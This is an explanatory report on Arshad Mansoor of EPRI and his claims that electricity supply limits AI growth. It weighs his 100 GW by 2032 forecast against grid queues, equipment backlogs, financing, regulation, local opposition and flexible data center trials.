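# Arshad Mansoor on electricity as a limit on the growth of AI

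## Who Arshad Mansoor is and what he claims

Arshad Mansoor is an electrical engineer and the president and chief executive of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry in the United States and abroad. For about three years he has spent most of his working time on how much electricity artificial intelligence will need and how soon power companies can supply it. AI models run on specialized chips in data centers, and a single new data center can now draw a gigawatt, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Mansoor says that power is becoming the bottleneck for AI. He also expects the United States to add about 100 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2032. The two claims seem to conflict, because that would be an enormous expansion for an industry short of power.

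Mansoor grew up in Bangladesh and earned his first degree at the Bangladesh University of Engineering and Technology, then a master's degree (1992) and a doctorate (1994) in electrical engineering at the University of Texas at Austin. According to a conference biography, DTECH's *Arshad Mansoor*, he holds five US patents and ran engineering at EPRI's power electronics center before heading a former subsidiary, EPRI Solutions. He later led EPRI's work on power delivery and then all of its research. He became president in January 2020 and chief executive a year later, when Michael Howard retired (The Business Standard, *Bangladeshi-American Arshad Mansoor elected EPRI CEO*, 2020). He has spent his career as a grid engineer and came to AI late, through the problem of supplying its electricity.

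### What EPRI does and who pays for it

EPRI has worked with the electricity sector since 1972. It has about 1,500 staff, including about 1,000 engineers and technologists, and laboratories in Massachusetts, North Carolina and Tennessee. Mansoor says its biggest laboratory is the grid, because EPRI's people work alongside power companies' engineers on plants and lines already in service. He described all this to Michael Liebreich, the energy analyst who founded BloombergNEF, in the Cleaning Up podcast episode *AI Has An Electricity Problem*.

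Power companies are EPRI's main customers. Its members account for roughly 90% of US electric utility revenue, according to EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*, and they advise on what EPRI studies. EPRI's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* show 2025 revenue of $509.6 million, including $244.4 million from membership fees and $261.8 million from project funding and contracts. Federal and state governments provided $67.3 million of the project and contract revenue. The 2024 tax filing in ProPublica's *Electric Power Research Institute Inc* lists no donations and shows that 97% of that year's revenue came from program services. Mansoor told Liebreich that EPRI works with more than 500 power companies "and now NVIDIA and Microsoft and Google". He did not say how much the technology companies contribute.

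Nearly everyone on that list gains if people believe Mansoor's forecasts. Utilities in rich countries have invested in grids for two decades while sales stayed flat, and Mansoor argues that new demand helps by spreading those costs over more customers. NVIDIA sells AI chips, and Google and Microsoft want their data centers connected quickly. If people expect fast growth, it is easier for these companies to get regulators to hurry.

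But EPRI's members also lose from a forecast that runs too high, because a utility that builds for customers who never arrive has to explain the cost to its regulator. Mansoor also does not simply talk up whatever his institute works on. Nuclear power is EPRI's largest research program and took more than a third of its 2025 spending, yet he told Liebreich that new reactor designs would supply only 0.5 to 1 of the 100 gigawatts by 2032. He is best read as a well-informed insider who is very good on what equipment exists and how long it takes to install, but whose demand forecasts need an outside check.

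### Power, energy and what a data center uses

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A data center that draws one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts, for one hour uses one gigawatt-hour of energy. At that rate, it would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours in a year. Households mostly pay for energy, but grid operators worry more about power because supply has to match demand at every moment, including the hottest afternoon of the summer.

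Demand can be measured at its peak or as an average, and even specialists can mix up the two in conversation. Liebreich put peak demand on the US grid at around 450 GW, and Mansoor replied that his 100 GW would be about a fourth of it. But 450 GW is close to average demand. The peak is roughly 750 GW, and 100 GW is about 13% of that. Mansoor compares the grid to a hotel that is full on public holidays and half empty the rest of the year. The owner has to build enough rooms for the holidays, even though many of them earn nothing most of the time.

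Installed capacity is the most that a plant can supply or a data center can draw, not its average over a year. Mansoor's 100 GW refers to installed capacity. He illustrates it by saying that the United States will add "two and a half UK", taking Britain's average demand as 40 GW. Comparing a maximum with an average makes the American addition look somewhat bigger than it is, by an amount that depends on how close to full the data centers run. EPRI similarly warns in its own 2026 work on data centers that announced capacity is a sign of what is in the pipeline, not a forecast of peak demand, because new sites take time to fill with machines and some will have their own power sources.

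Most of the electricity in an AI data center goes to the chips. AI work relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nearly all the power they draw turns into heat, so the data center needs more power for pumps, fans and chillers to remove the heat. The networking equipment that passes data between thousands of chips also uses power.

The chips sit in cabinets called racks. Mansoor has said that a rack that used to need 30 kilowatts is heading for 1.2 megawatts, forty times as much. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt, so one such rack would use about as much power as a thousand homes. Chips also change every three to five years, while a substation (the site where power steps down from high-voltage lines) stays in place for decades. Mansoor gives the example of a utility that builds a substation for a 400-megawatt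 customer, who five years later wants 600.

These buildings are used for two kinds of computing, training and inference. Training produces a model by having a large group of chips work together, often for weeks or months, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training one of the largest models concentrates a lot of electricity demand in one job, and EPRI and the research institute Epoch AI have estimated that a leading run could need more than four gigawatts by 2030. Demand from inference grows with the number of users and the amount of work each gives the model.

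Before any of this can start, the developer has to ask a utility or grid operator for a connection, and these requests make up the connection queue. The queue is a poor guide to what developers will build, because a developer can request connections in several places for the same project and a speculator can request one without having a project. Manjuré (2026), in *EPRI’s Headroom Framework*, lists duplicate requests among the obstacles to forecasting for grid planners. Liebreich gives the example of Texas, which by his figures has a 77 GW grid and 410 GW in the queue. Mansoor agrees with him completely. He says it is wrong to treat the queue as demand, and that requiring a deposit of a few million dollars per request clears out much of it.

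### What he has said, and when

Mansoor says he first heard of a gigawatt-scale data center at a meeting of developers and hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that build and run the largest data centers. He told Liebreich in mid-2026 that this was "almost three years ago", so in the second half of 2023. EPRI then began studying whether the number was real.

Liebreich recalls that he and Mansoor both spoke about AI at a Power Summit held by Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, in a year he does not give. Liebreich urged caution because earlier predictions of runaway electricity demand from the Internet and cryptocurrency had been wrong. As he remembers it, Mansoor stood up and answered that the industry was creating an artificial brain and that nobody could grasp how much electricity it would take. Mansoor did not dispute this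 account when he heard it, and asked, "So what would you say now?"

He made more practical claims in an interview with the podcast Energy Evolution at CERAWeek, the energy industry's annual conference in Houston, probably in March 2025. He said that US grid planning had much room for improvement, and that more flexible demand could keep household bills from rising as consumption grew. *New Dawn Rising*, an EPRI post on Energy Central from the same month, is closer to his later argument. It puts the gap between how fast companies build data centers and how fast utilities connect them on the "critical path" of AI development. The post is unsigned, so it is evidence only of EPRI's thinking.

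Mansoor opened EPRI's Summer Seminar for power executives, held in Coronado, California, on August 11 and 12, 2025. EPRI Journal's *When Knowledge Demands Power* (2025) reports his remarks. He cited 50 and 100 GW as numbers he was hearing "thrown around", not yet as his own estimates. He showed the audience how many substations Con Edison, New York City's utility, had built over 70 years, and said, "100 gigawatts seems like a lot. But we have done it." He added that the return of manufacturing to the United States would create another 50 GW of demand that most utilities' plans left out. For the next 12 to 18 months, he said, much of the answer would have to come from headroom, the new demand that the existing grid can serve without new plants or lines.

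By CERAWeek in March 2026, that last point had become his main theme. EPRI published a common vocabulary for data center flexibility, the ability to draw less from the grid for some hours. Sightline Climate quotes Mansoor describing flexibility as the "third leg of the speed-to-power stool", with power plants and transmission lines as the other two. Speed to power is how soon a new data center can get the electricity it needs. He also told Semafor, for *Data centers’ new strategy to reduce power crunch* (2026), that bureaucracy, supply chains and engineering prevented technology companies from solving the problem just by building their own power plants.

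His fullest statement is his interview with Liebreich. They recorded it in London in mid-2026, a week after the city's climate week, and it was released on August 12, according to the Cleaning Up newsletter. In the interview, Mansoor adopted the 100 GW figure as a forecast and bet Liebreich a dinner on it. He also said that EPRI's own report from some six months earlier was "already obsolete". There is little on the public record since then. EPRI scheduled him for a discussion of extreme heat and infrastructure on September 23, during New York's Climate Week, and assigned colleagues to the sessions on AI.

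### The claim itself

People are likely to quote Mansoor's statement that "power is becoming the bottleneck for growth of AI". He said it in reply to Liebreich, who had objected that data centers want full power around the clock and would never agree to cut back. Mansoor replied that this used to be true. He was using the bottleneck to explain why data center owners would now accept terms they once refused, not predicting that AI would stall.

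Elsewhere in the conversation he sounds almost carefree about supply. Liebreich pointed out that the industry had added only about 2.5 GW of AI computing in the previous year and would eventually have to add more than 30 GW a year to reach 100 GW. Mansoor answered that regulations and markets were changing in ways he had not seen in 30 years, and said, "When there is a need, it will happen."

That alone is closer to faith than to argument, because needing transformers does not ensure that they will be built by a given date. His historical evidence is stronger. He says American and European grids grew by 3 to 5% a year in the 1960s and have since lost the "muscle memory". Adding 100 GW to a peak of roughly 750 GW over six years would require growth of only about 2.1% a year, even if every new data center drew its maximum at the hour of peak demand. That is slower than the industry once managed,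 though other new demand would add to it. The Con Edison chart is much weaker evidence, since it covers one company and 70 years. A national growth rate also hides local difficulties. In the 1960s, new demand came from millions of homes and factories, while much of it now comes in gigawatt-sized requests from customers who want a connection within two or three years.

Mansoor describes a problem of timing. He asks developers to choose between a connection in three years with some conditions and one in five years without them. The data center gets built either way. He and Liebreich both think AI will be very large by 2040 or 2050, but they disagree about the next five or six years.

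Asked about local opposition to data centers, Mansoor said that public acceptance would be "the number one bottleneck" of the next five years, ahead of a stock market crash or a shortage of gas turbines and transformers. This seems to conflict with his better-known statement about electricity. One way to reconcile the two is that communities that refuse data centers and power lines lengthen the wait for electricity, but Mansoor does not say this explicitly.

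Mansoor speaks enthusiastically about AI. He thinks generative AI will matter more than the printing press, canals, railroads and cars combined, and he expects small computing units to start appearing in people's homes within a year. These views concern how widely people will use the technology and how much it will change their lives. He has published no forecast of what AI models will be able to do, or of how much less capable they would be in 2030 if the power came late.

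## How much AI capacity he expects to be built by 2032

Mansoor starts his forecast from the size of the sites developers now ask for. He told Cleaning Up that a single facility can draw 1,000 megawatts, more than even America's steel mills did. When he first heard of such a site, in 2023, nobody was running one. Amazon opened the first gigawatt AI campus in late 2025, a 1.1 GW site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that cost $35 billion, according to Jigar Shah (2026), an energy entrepreneur who once ran the US Department of Energy's loan office.

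OpenAI's Stargate program has plans for more than 9 GW at seven American sites. At its campus in Abilene, Texas, the plans exceeded the available power. The Information reported that the builders expected 1.2 GW there by mid-2026 and that Oracle's Larry Ellison had talked of 20 buildings. People involved in the project said that the Texas grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines arrived some years later. OpenAI had promised 30 GW by 2030 and built roughly 2 GW by the spring of 2026, according to a count repeated in Ehsan (2026), *Big Tech Is Making ‘Empty Promises’ on 500 Gigawatts of Data Centers*. Still, the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

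Each rack is also using more power, moving toward the 1.2 megawatts that Mansoor describes. Shah puts the average rack at under 8 kilowatts in 2024 and the newest AI systems at more than 100. He adds that air cooling is no longer enough at about 30 kilowatts, and that most existing rented data centers can't deliver more than 25 kilowatts per rack without being rebuilt. AI companies therefore mostly need new buildings, most of which need new grid connections.

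Mansoor also expects computing to spread into vacant offices, warehouses and homes. He cites Span, which makes smart circuit-breaker panels and has teamed up with NVIDIA to add a GPU. Shah estimates that 65 to 75% of AI computing could run in facilities well below 100 megawatts, which gives the idea some support. But a 50-megawatt building is far larger than a home unit. If each home unit drew 5 kilowatts, it would take 200,000 homes to match one gigawatt campus. Home units could add very little to the 100 GW, even if they had a large effect on neighborhood wires.

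### The bet with Liebreich

At the end of 2024, Liebreich published a forecast of 30 GW of new AI capacity in the United States by 2030. Mansoor told him to change it. Liebreich instead proposed a bet, with dinner at an Indian restaurant in London as the stake, and Mansoor predicted 100 GW within six years. Liebreich thinks 50 GW by 2032 is more realistic.

Mansoor and Liebreich never settled what they were counting. Mansoor first spoke of 100 GW of new demand, then of installed capacity, and finally shook hands on Liebreich's phrase, "additional AI compute". These can be very different amounts. Epoch AI estimates the power needed to run the world's AI chips by adding up their rated power and multiplying by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else. By that method, 40 GW of chips would need 100 GW of data center capacity. "By 2032" could also mean the start or the end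 of the year, a difference of 20 GW or more at the pace needed to reach Mansoor's figure.

He is less committed to 100 GW than the bet suggests. Later in the conversation he called "60, 80, 100 gigawatt" in 2032 "very realistic". The low end of that range is only 10 GW above Liebreich's guess.

Some other forecasts are higher and some are lower. Goldman Sachs expects American data centers to need 72 GW of new capacity through 2030 and to be 45 GW short by 2028, Fortune (2026) reports. Toby Rice, who runs the gas producer EQT and has a commercial interest in high demand, has said that AI and other large users may need as much as 100 GW, according to Energy Connects' *Supply Crunch Threatens US Need for 106 Gigawatts of New Power*. The property company JLL is much more cautious, forecasting in its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* that the whole world will add just under 100 GW of data centers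 of every kind between 2026 and 2030.

In the scenarios in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026*, data centers use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030. If the country's average demand is about 500 GW by then, they would draw 45 to 85 GW on average, including ordinary data centers as well as AI. The top of that range would put the country on course for Mansoor's number, while the bottom would leave most of the building to be done between 2030 and 2032. Mansoor calls EPRI's recent report obsolete, apparently meaning that it was too low, but he gave no new calculation. Utilities, however, have tended to overestimate growth in demand. Shah cites research that their forecasts overshot actual growth by 8% over five years and 23% over ten.

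### From 10 gigawatts a year to 33

Liebreich's main objection, which he takes from Shah, is about the rate of building. He says Shah started from the 2.5 GW added in 2025 and assumed that every supply chain would grow quickly, with 3 GW added in 2026, 5 in 2027, 7 in 2028 and so on. That gave a total of 34 GW by 2030, with about 10 GW of it added in 2030. Reaching 100 GW by the end of 2032 would then mean adding 66 GW in two years, or 33 GW a year, which Liebreich called an "improbable step change".

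According to Ehsan, Shah also gave a higher figure on the Prof G Markets podcast, where he said the industry can build at most 50 GW of data centers by 2030. He named the grid, transformers, GPUs, memory and ordinary processors as the limits. Starting from 50 GW, the industry would need to add 25 GW a year in 2031 and 2032 to reach Mansoor's figure.

Mansoor's reply, that supply follows need, doesn't address this arithmetic. A better reply would have been that the sudden jump appears because Liebreich attaches Mansoor's total to the end of Shah's path, where growth in annual additions slows from 67% in 2027 to about 11% in 2030. Someone who expects 100 GW would also expect faster growth before 2030. The table compares Liebreich's version with two steady paths to the same total.

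| GW added in the year | Shah's path, then a jump to 100 GW | Steady growth of 51% from 3 GW | Steady growth of 19% from 8 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2027 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2028 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| 2029 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| 2030 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 2031 | 33 | 24 | 19 |
| 2032 | 33 | 36 | 23 |
| Total by 2030 | 34 | 40 | 58 |

(Figures are rounded. The 9 GW for 2029 is what the other numbers in Liebreich's account leave over.)

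Growth of 51% a year for six years is demanding but not impossible. Liebreich's 50 GW, by contrast, implies that additions almost stop growing after 2030.

The right-hand column is there because the starting figure of 2.5 or 3 GW a year looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Even if only half of those chips were sold in 2025, and only a third of that half went to the United States, the country would have received 5 GW of chips that year.

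Spending also suggests a higher figure. Ehsan lists 2026 investment plans of about $200 billion at Amazon, $175 to $185 billion at Alphabet and $125 to $145 billion at Meta, and Microsoft spent at an annual rate of over $120 billion in its latest quarter. A gigawatt of AI data center costs up to $50 billion, as Shah told David Roberts (2026) in *Doing data centers the not-dumb way*, so the combined total of roughly $640 billion would buy nearly 13 GW. Some of the money will go abroad, to ordinary cloud computing, or to sites that open later, but the total is still hard to reconcile with 3 GW. If the United States is adding about 8 GW in 2026, Mansoor's forecast requires growth of only 19% a year. Much of the disagreement between the two men therefore depends on a number for 2025 that neither of them examined.

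### Queues and order books

Mansoor, Shah and Liebreich each expect developers to build about a tenth or less of the data center capacity they have requested in connection queues. Mansoor expects about 5 GW in Britain, where Liebreich puts the queue at 50 GW. Shah expects about 30 GW in Texas from a queue that he says could be 300 GW. Liebreich puts the Texas queue at 410 GW and thinks 10 to 40 GW is likely to be built.

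Mansoor says deposits have cleaned up the American queues, but Liebreich wasn't convinced. Deposits typically come to $2 million to $5 million for a 500-megawatt request. Liebreich estimates that such a data center costs $30 billion, so a developer hoping to sell a portfolio of projects to investors will happily pay $5 million to make one look real. Mansoor answered that the serious companies will pay, which is true but doesn't show that the others won't. The Texas figures don't suggest that the queue there has been cleaned up, either.

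But utilities are setting tougher terms. They now often ask developers for large letters of credit, or for a commitment to pay for power whether or not they use it, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI supply chain. Shah reports that by March 2026 utilities in 36 states had 77 special tariffs for large customers in place or awaiting approval, mostly with minimum contract terms, deposits and exit fees. An exit fee deters a developer without a real project much more than a $5 million deposit does.

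Mansoor prefers to look at what factories have agreed to make. He can read the big gas turbine manufacturers' backlogs every quarter, and he does the same for solar panels and transformers. This method is sensible and gives his estimate some support. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding orders for generating equipment at AI sites alone, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. But Shah told Roberts that off-grid data centers install about 50% more generating capacity than they need, because the rapid swings in power demand from AI training break the generators. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators would support 50 GW of data centers, some of which may be outside the United States.

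Power plants on the grid will add to this, but slowly at first. S&P Global expects the United States to add more than 400 GW of capacity through 2030, over 80% of it solar, batteries and gas, with gas contributing roughly 80 GW. In another analysis, limited to gas plants that feed the grid, the firm expects 55 to 65 GW to be added between 2025 and 2030. That is about double what it expected before the data center boom, but still less than the new demand requires. It expects the shortage to be worst through 2028 and 2029, before supply begins to catch up.

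Developers can afford to pay more for power, but that may not get it built sooner. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data center, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, so paying double for it would barely change the total. An extra $100 billion on 100 GW of generation would cover 20 years of the turbine makers' investment at current rates. But an analyst quoted by S&P Global calls the shortage in PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey, largely physical, because paying more doesn't produce turbines in the short term. She expects a shortfall there to begin in 2027 or 2028 and reach about 30 GW in the early 2030s.

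Transformers and high-voltage breakers are also in short supply. SemiAnalysis describes utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the equipment isn't available. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers.

Six years is long enough to build factories, and Mansoor points to a new Hitachi transformer plant in the United States. If supply is tight until 2029 and then loosens, most of his 100 GW would come late, a pattern Liebreich finds improbable. The evidence on equipment makes this pattern more likely than Liebreich suggests, but it doesn't show that the country could reach 33 GW a year.

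Order books can also mislead, as Liebreich illustrates with an example. In the 2000s, solar companies that wanted to sell shares had to show analysts that they had secured silicon. They signed binding contracts at $400 to $500 a kilogram for a material that had cost $20, and after the bubble it cost $20 again. Liebreich expects the same of gas turbines, which he thinks will "become available for other uses" after a crash.

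### Nuclear power comes too late

Mansoor is most cautious about nuclear power. He estimates that advanced reactors will provide 0.5 to 1 GW by 2032, because he thinks the industry has to build about ten of one design before it can build a hundred, and the first ten could take seven to nine years. He draws this rule from hydro, solar and earlier reactors. Liebreich would allow a few gigawatts by 2032, which Mansoor called possible.

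Existing nuclear plants can help sooner than new ones. Mansoor says that owners are bringing about 2 GW of closed reactors back into service, and that some working plants could go from 800 MW to 1,000 MW. He expects advanced reactors to matter after 2035 and to reach the present scale of wind and solar around 2045. Liebreich considers that forecast to be at the optimistic end, since he calculates that it would take 2,000 reactors of 300 MW each. He also thinks costs will fall only after 20 to 40 reactors of the same design have been built. They agreed to meet again in 2028 to see whether builders have started on ten reactors in the United States, ten in China and ten elsewhere. Mansoor counts perhaps two confirmed commercial projects in North America now.

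Mansoor told Liebreich that he gets no pleasure from a nuclear timeline "that is not grounded in reality", but he applies a looser standard to data centers. He judges nuclear timelines by counting reactors and years, whereas he justifies 100 GW of computing mostly by the need for it.

### A financial correction

Liebreich puts the chance of reaching 2032 without a correction "as close to zero as I can imagine". He says the hyperscalers are committing about $2 trillion, which looks affordable beside their combined market value of $15 to $20 trillion but amounts to their whole balance sheet. A large share goes on chips that last about five years, whereas canals and railways, which also attracted too much money, lasted longer.

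Mansoor agrees that a stock market correction is "absolutely" coming, but he argues that AI will matter far more than the internet did, and that its infrastructure is being built over 10 to 15 years, whereas railways and electricity took 40 to 60. He may be right about that and still be wrong about 2032. The internet went on to change the world after the 2000 crash, but raising money was still hard in 2002. If building on the table's 51% path stopped for two years and then resumed where it left off, the total in 2032 would be 40 GW.

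Money is already getting tighter. The hyperscalers' investment is on course to exceed the cash they take in by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. At $50 billion a gigawatt, Liebreich's 33 GW a year would cost $1.65 trillion annually, more than two and a half times what the four largest spenders plan for 2026. Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI, who studied Anthropic's expansion, thinks financing is unlikely to stop the leading companies in the near term. But shareholders can still punish heavy spending. Meta's stock fell 9% on April 30, 2026, after its investment turned out higher than expected, Ehsan reports. A fall like that makes it more expensive to raise money but doesn't cancel turbine orders. The forecast would be in more trouble if lenders pulled back, which is what worries Liebreich most.

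### Public opposition

Mansoor ranks public acceptance above all these limits, and a good deal of evidence suggests it matters. Shah reports that local opposition blocked or stalled more than $156 billion of data center projects in 2025, and that only 44% of Americans in one poll would welcome a data center nearby. By 2026, more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states were holding up $130 billion of projects, according to Volts' *Making sense of the data center backlash*. At $50 billion a gigawatt, that is only 2.6 GW, though it would be several times more if the total excludes the cost of the chips. On these figures, opposition has not yet held up much of the 100 GW. Mansoor's ranking holds only if opposition keeps growing, and he says it is in its infancy.

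He thinks the main cause of the opposition is fear of AI itself, and mentions the graduates who booed when speakers brought it up. He compares the opponents to people who resisted railways, cars and electricity, and warns that the Ottoman Empire never recovered from banning electricity between 1880 and 1910, while Britain founded an electricity board and Germany created Siemens. The history is shaky, since Siemens dates from 1847 and Britain set up its Central Electricity Board in 1926, both outside that period. He also picks only technologies that turned out well. Liebreich objected that dirty air and higher bills are real harms to the people who live nearby, whatever AI does for everyone else.

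Shah thinks electricity bills are the main cause. In PJM, the price customers pay to have enough power plants available rose by more than 1,000% over two auctions, mostly because of data centers. Some of the industry's attempts to bypass the grid make matters worse. Canary Media's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem* describes an NAACP lawsuit alleging that one project's gas turbines run without the required permits and pollute majority-Black neighborhoods.

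The EPRI paper *Win-Win Watts* describes Mansoor's remedy. Under it, hyperscalers pay for the power plants and lines they need, and their electricity purchases spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales, so everyone else pays less than they otherwise would. Local taxes from the data centers help fund schools and reduce property taxes. He says teachers near one Louisiana project now receive bonuses that bring their pay up to New York levels. EPRI is preparing 13 case studies of this kind, and he wants 300 within a year.

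There is some evidence that such deals can work. Shah cites projections that Google's agreements with two Minnesota utilities will save other customers $1.7 to $1.9 billion over 15 years. But these deals address high bills, which Mansoor says are not the main problem. If he is right that people oppose data centers because they fear AI, cheaper electricity may not change their minds.

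## Speed to power: long waits for the grid and flexible data centers

Data centers have to wait for electricity even when their neighbors welcome them. Mansoor says hyperscalers want a connection within two years, while new power plants and lines usually take longer. He proposes connecting data centers sooner if they agree to draw less from the grid in the few hours a year when it is short of power.

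Estimates of the delay vary because they measure different things. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's often-quoted median of five years is the time new power plants take from requesting a connection to starting operation, not the time data centers wait. Semafor reports that David Dardis of Constellation put the wait for new round-the-clock generation at ten years, but Constellation owns many of the country's nuclear plants and gains if customers buy from existing plants instead. *Powering Data Centers in a High Growth Era* (Ratnayake, 2026), a set of EPRI slides, puts "2 yr" next to "7 yr" without explaining either number. For data centers themselves, *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Berkeley Lab report, lists the length of the wait among the things developers can't reliably predict.

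The United States built about 1,700 miles of new high-voltage line a year from 2010 to 2014, but only 350 miles a year from 2020 to 2023, according to Manjuré. Annual spending on transmission rose over the decade from about $20 billion to more than $30 billion, but over 90% of it went to reliability work and refurbishment. Grid operators have been reforming how they connect new power plants. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*, reported that a study by the trade group Advanced Energy United found no evidence as of June 2026 that operators were processing requests faster.

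### Rules that are still changing

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, for a national rule on connecting customers that draw 20 megawatts or more. FERC chose a slower route, ordering six regional grid operators on June 18, 2026, to justify their existing rules within 60 days or explain how they would change them. The orders did not themselves change any rules, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

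One of FERC's demands is for new kinds of transmission service for large customers willing to limit their use, which is close to Mansoor's remedy. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains, already offers large customers up to seven years of "non-firm" service, which means it can cut their supply when the grid is short of capacity.

PJM, whose territory includes the huge data center cluster in northern Virginia, has had more trouble. It wanted to reduce power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed new proposals on November 16, and PJM now wants to study new power plants and large customers together in a single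 one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Miller (2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*), writing for a group of corporate power buyers, argues that this would slow both down.

Texas sets its own rules, because its grid is mostly outside FERC's authority. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers of 75 megawatts or more. They must disclose duplicate requests within the state, and those who connect after 2025 must let the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency.

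Mansoor expects flexibility to be the biggest change in the power industry over the next 12 to 24 months. Kahrl and Frick are more cautious, and PJM's experience supports them. They think utilities could simplify applications within one or two years, but that structural changes, including non-firm transmission service, need longer.

### Four ways to power a data center

In *Reconciling the Value of Grid Interconnection and Speed to Power*, EPRI's Thomas Wilson describes four strategies for powering data centers. Most data centers today have an inflexible grid connection, which lets them draw full power at any hour. Where the grid can't offer that in time, Wilson sees developers accepting a flexible connection, running on temporary on-site power until the grid connection arrives, or staying off the grid permanently.

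Mansoor told Semafor that bureaucracy, supply chains and engineering limit how far companies can rely on their own plants. He didn't elaborate, but there is evidence for each. Companies that build on-site gas plants need air permits and compete with utilities for scarce turbines. Ratnayake warns that rapid swings in an AI data center's demand can fatigue and damage turbine shafts. An isolated data center also has to buy its own spare generators, because it can't draw on a large grid's many other plants when one fails.

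Manjuré adds that off-grid power usually costs more, but the large orders for on-site generators show that many developers would rather pay extra than wait. Mansoor is probably right that these plants won't be enough, but they will supply a good part of what gets built before 2030.

### Using the half-empty hotel

Mansoor bases his remedy on a comparison of the grid to a hotel that is half empty on average. The 50% is about right for the United States, where average demand is around 60% of the peak and utilities keep more plants in reserve beyond what the peak requires. A data center that agrees to cut back during the few periods when the grid is full can use capacity that already exists. Headroom, as Manjuré defines it, must be available "across all time periods", so a single hour when the grid is strained can determine how much power is available to a customer who never cuts back.

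The best-known estimate is that flexible data centers could add as much as 100 GW without extensive new plants or lines if they cut their power use by roughly 25% for up to 200 hours a year. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) cites this estimate and describes the cuts as taking up "far less than 1% of the time", but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year. The phrase may refer to the lost energy, which would be about 0.6% of the annual total.

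A bigger problem with the estimate is that 100 GW of data centers would still draw 75 GW after a 25% cut. The existing grid could serve them only if it had that much to spare in its worst hour, or if the data centers cut far more than 25% in that hour. Mansoor made a more modest claim on Cleaning Up, saying that with flexibility, 100 GW of data centers might need only 50 GW of new infrastructure. With a 25% cut, existing spare capacity would have to supply the remaining 25 GW, about 3% of the national peak, which seems plausible.

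### What counts as flexible

Mansoor says that data center owners and utilities haven't been using the same terms. A utility that asks a data center to "flex" might mean for four hours or fifty, once a year or every week. To address this, EPRI worked with more than 65 organizations to develop Flex MOSAIC, a voluntary classification, through DCFlex, its research program on flexible data centers. Flex MOSAIC classifies sites by how much power they can cut, how quickly, for how long and how often, according to Compass Datacenters' *EPRI Launches Flex MOSAIC to Reduce ‘Time to Power’ for Data Centers* (2026). Ratnayake gives these figures for the five classes.

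| Class | What the data center can handle | Notice | Length of a cut | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rare shortages | A day | Under 5 hours | About 1% |
| B | Frequent shortages | A day | Under 5 hours | About 5% or more |
| C | A and B, plus long shortages | A day | 24 hours or more | Under 10% |
| D | A and B, plus sudden shortages | Over 5 minutes | Under 2 hours | Over 8% |
| E | All of these | Over 5 minutes | 24 hours or more | Over 30% |

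If the last column refers to hours, class A means about 88 hours a year. The 100 GW estimate is based on 200 hours, which would require data centers in a higher class. The table also has no column for the size of the cut, even though EPRI includes size in its classification and a grid planner would need to know it.

Google, Meta and NVIDIA were among the first participants, along with the grid operators for California, the Midwest and the Great Plains. The launch announcement doesn't name PJM or the Texas grid operator, whose regions are among those with the most data center construction. EPRI's tools and datasets for using the classes were planned for release after October 2026.

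Mansoor says there are at least six to eight ways for a data center to be flexible, and he considers backup generators the easiest. A 500-megawatt data center normally has 500 megawatts of them, and he suggests giving them enough fuel for 80 hours. He also mentions batteries, and microgrids that can separate from the grid and power the data center alone. EPRI is working on one such microgrid in Arizona with engines from Caterpillar and Wärtsilä. None of these has to slow the computing. A data center can also slow or pause some jobs, or send them to another data center.

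### The trials in Phoenix and London

EPRI has helped run two field trials of slowing the computing itself. Both used software that Emerald AI sells, and employees of Emerald, EPRI and NVIDIA helped write both papers on the trials.

In May 2025, Colangelo and colleagues tested software for reducing power use on 256 NVIDIA chips in an Oracle data center in Phoenix. They sorted jobs by how much each could be slowed. Some could lose up to half their speed over several hours, while others, such as answering users in real time, could lose none. On two days when local utilities expected high demand, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours. It limited the power of individual chips, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit. But the team had measured beforehand how each job responded to less power, which an ordinary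 cloud provider might not be able to do.

The London trial was harder. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran a 130-kilowatt cluster of 96 newer NVIDIA chips for five days, and the software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. EPRI and the British grid company National Grid sent the cluster 22 requests, some with no warning. One imitated the surge in demand when millions of people get up during a break in a televised football match. Another was based on a 2019 power failure after a lightning strike, and the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. Other cuts ranged from 10 to 40% and lasted two to ten hours. The cluster met every target. The most important jobs ran at nearly full speed, while less important ones slowed down or waited.

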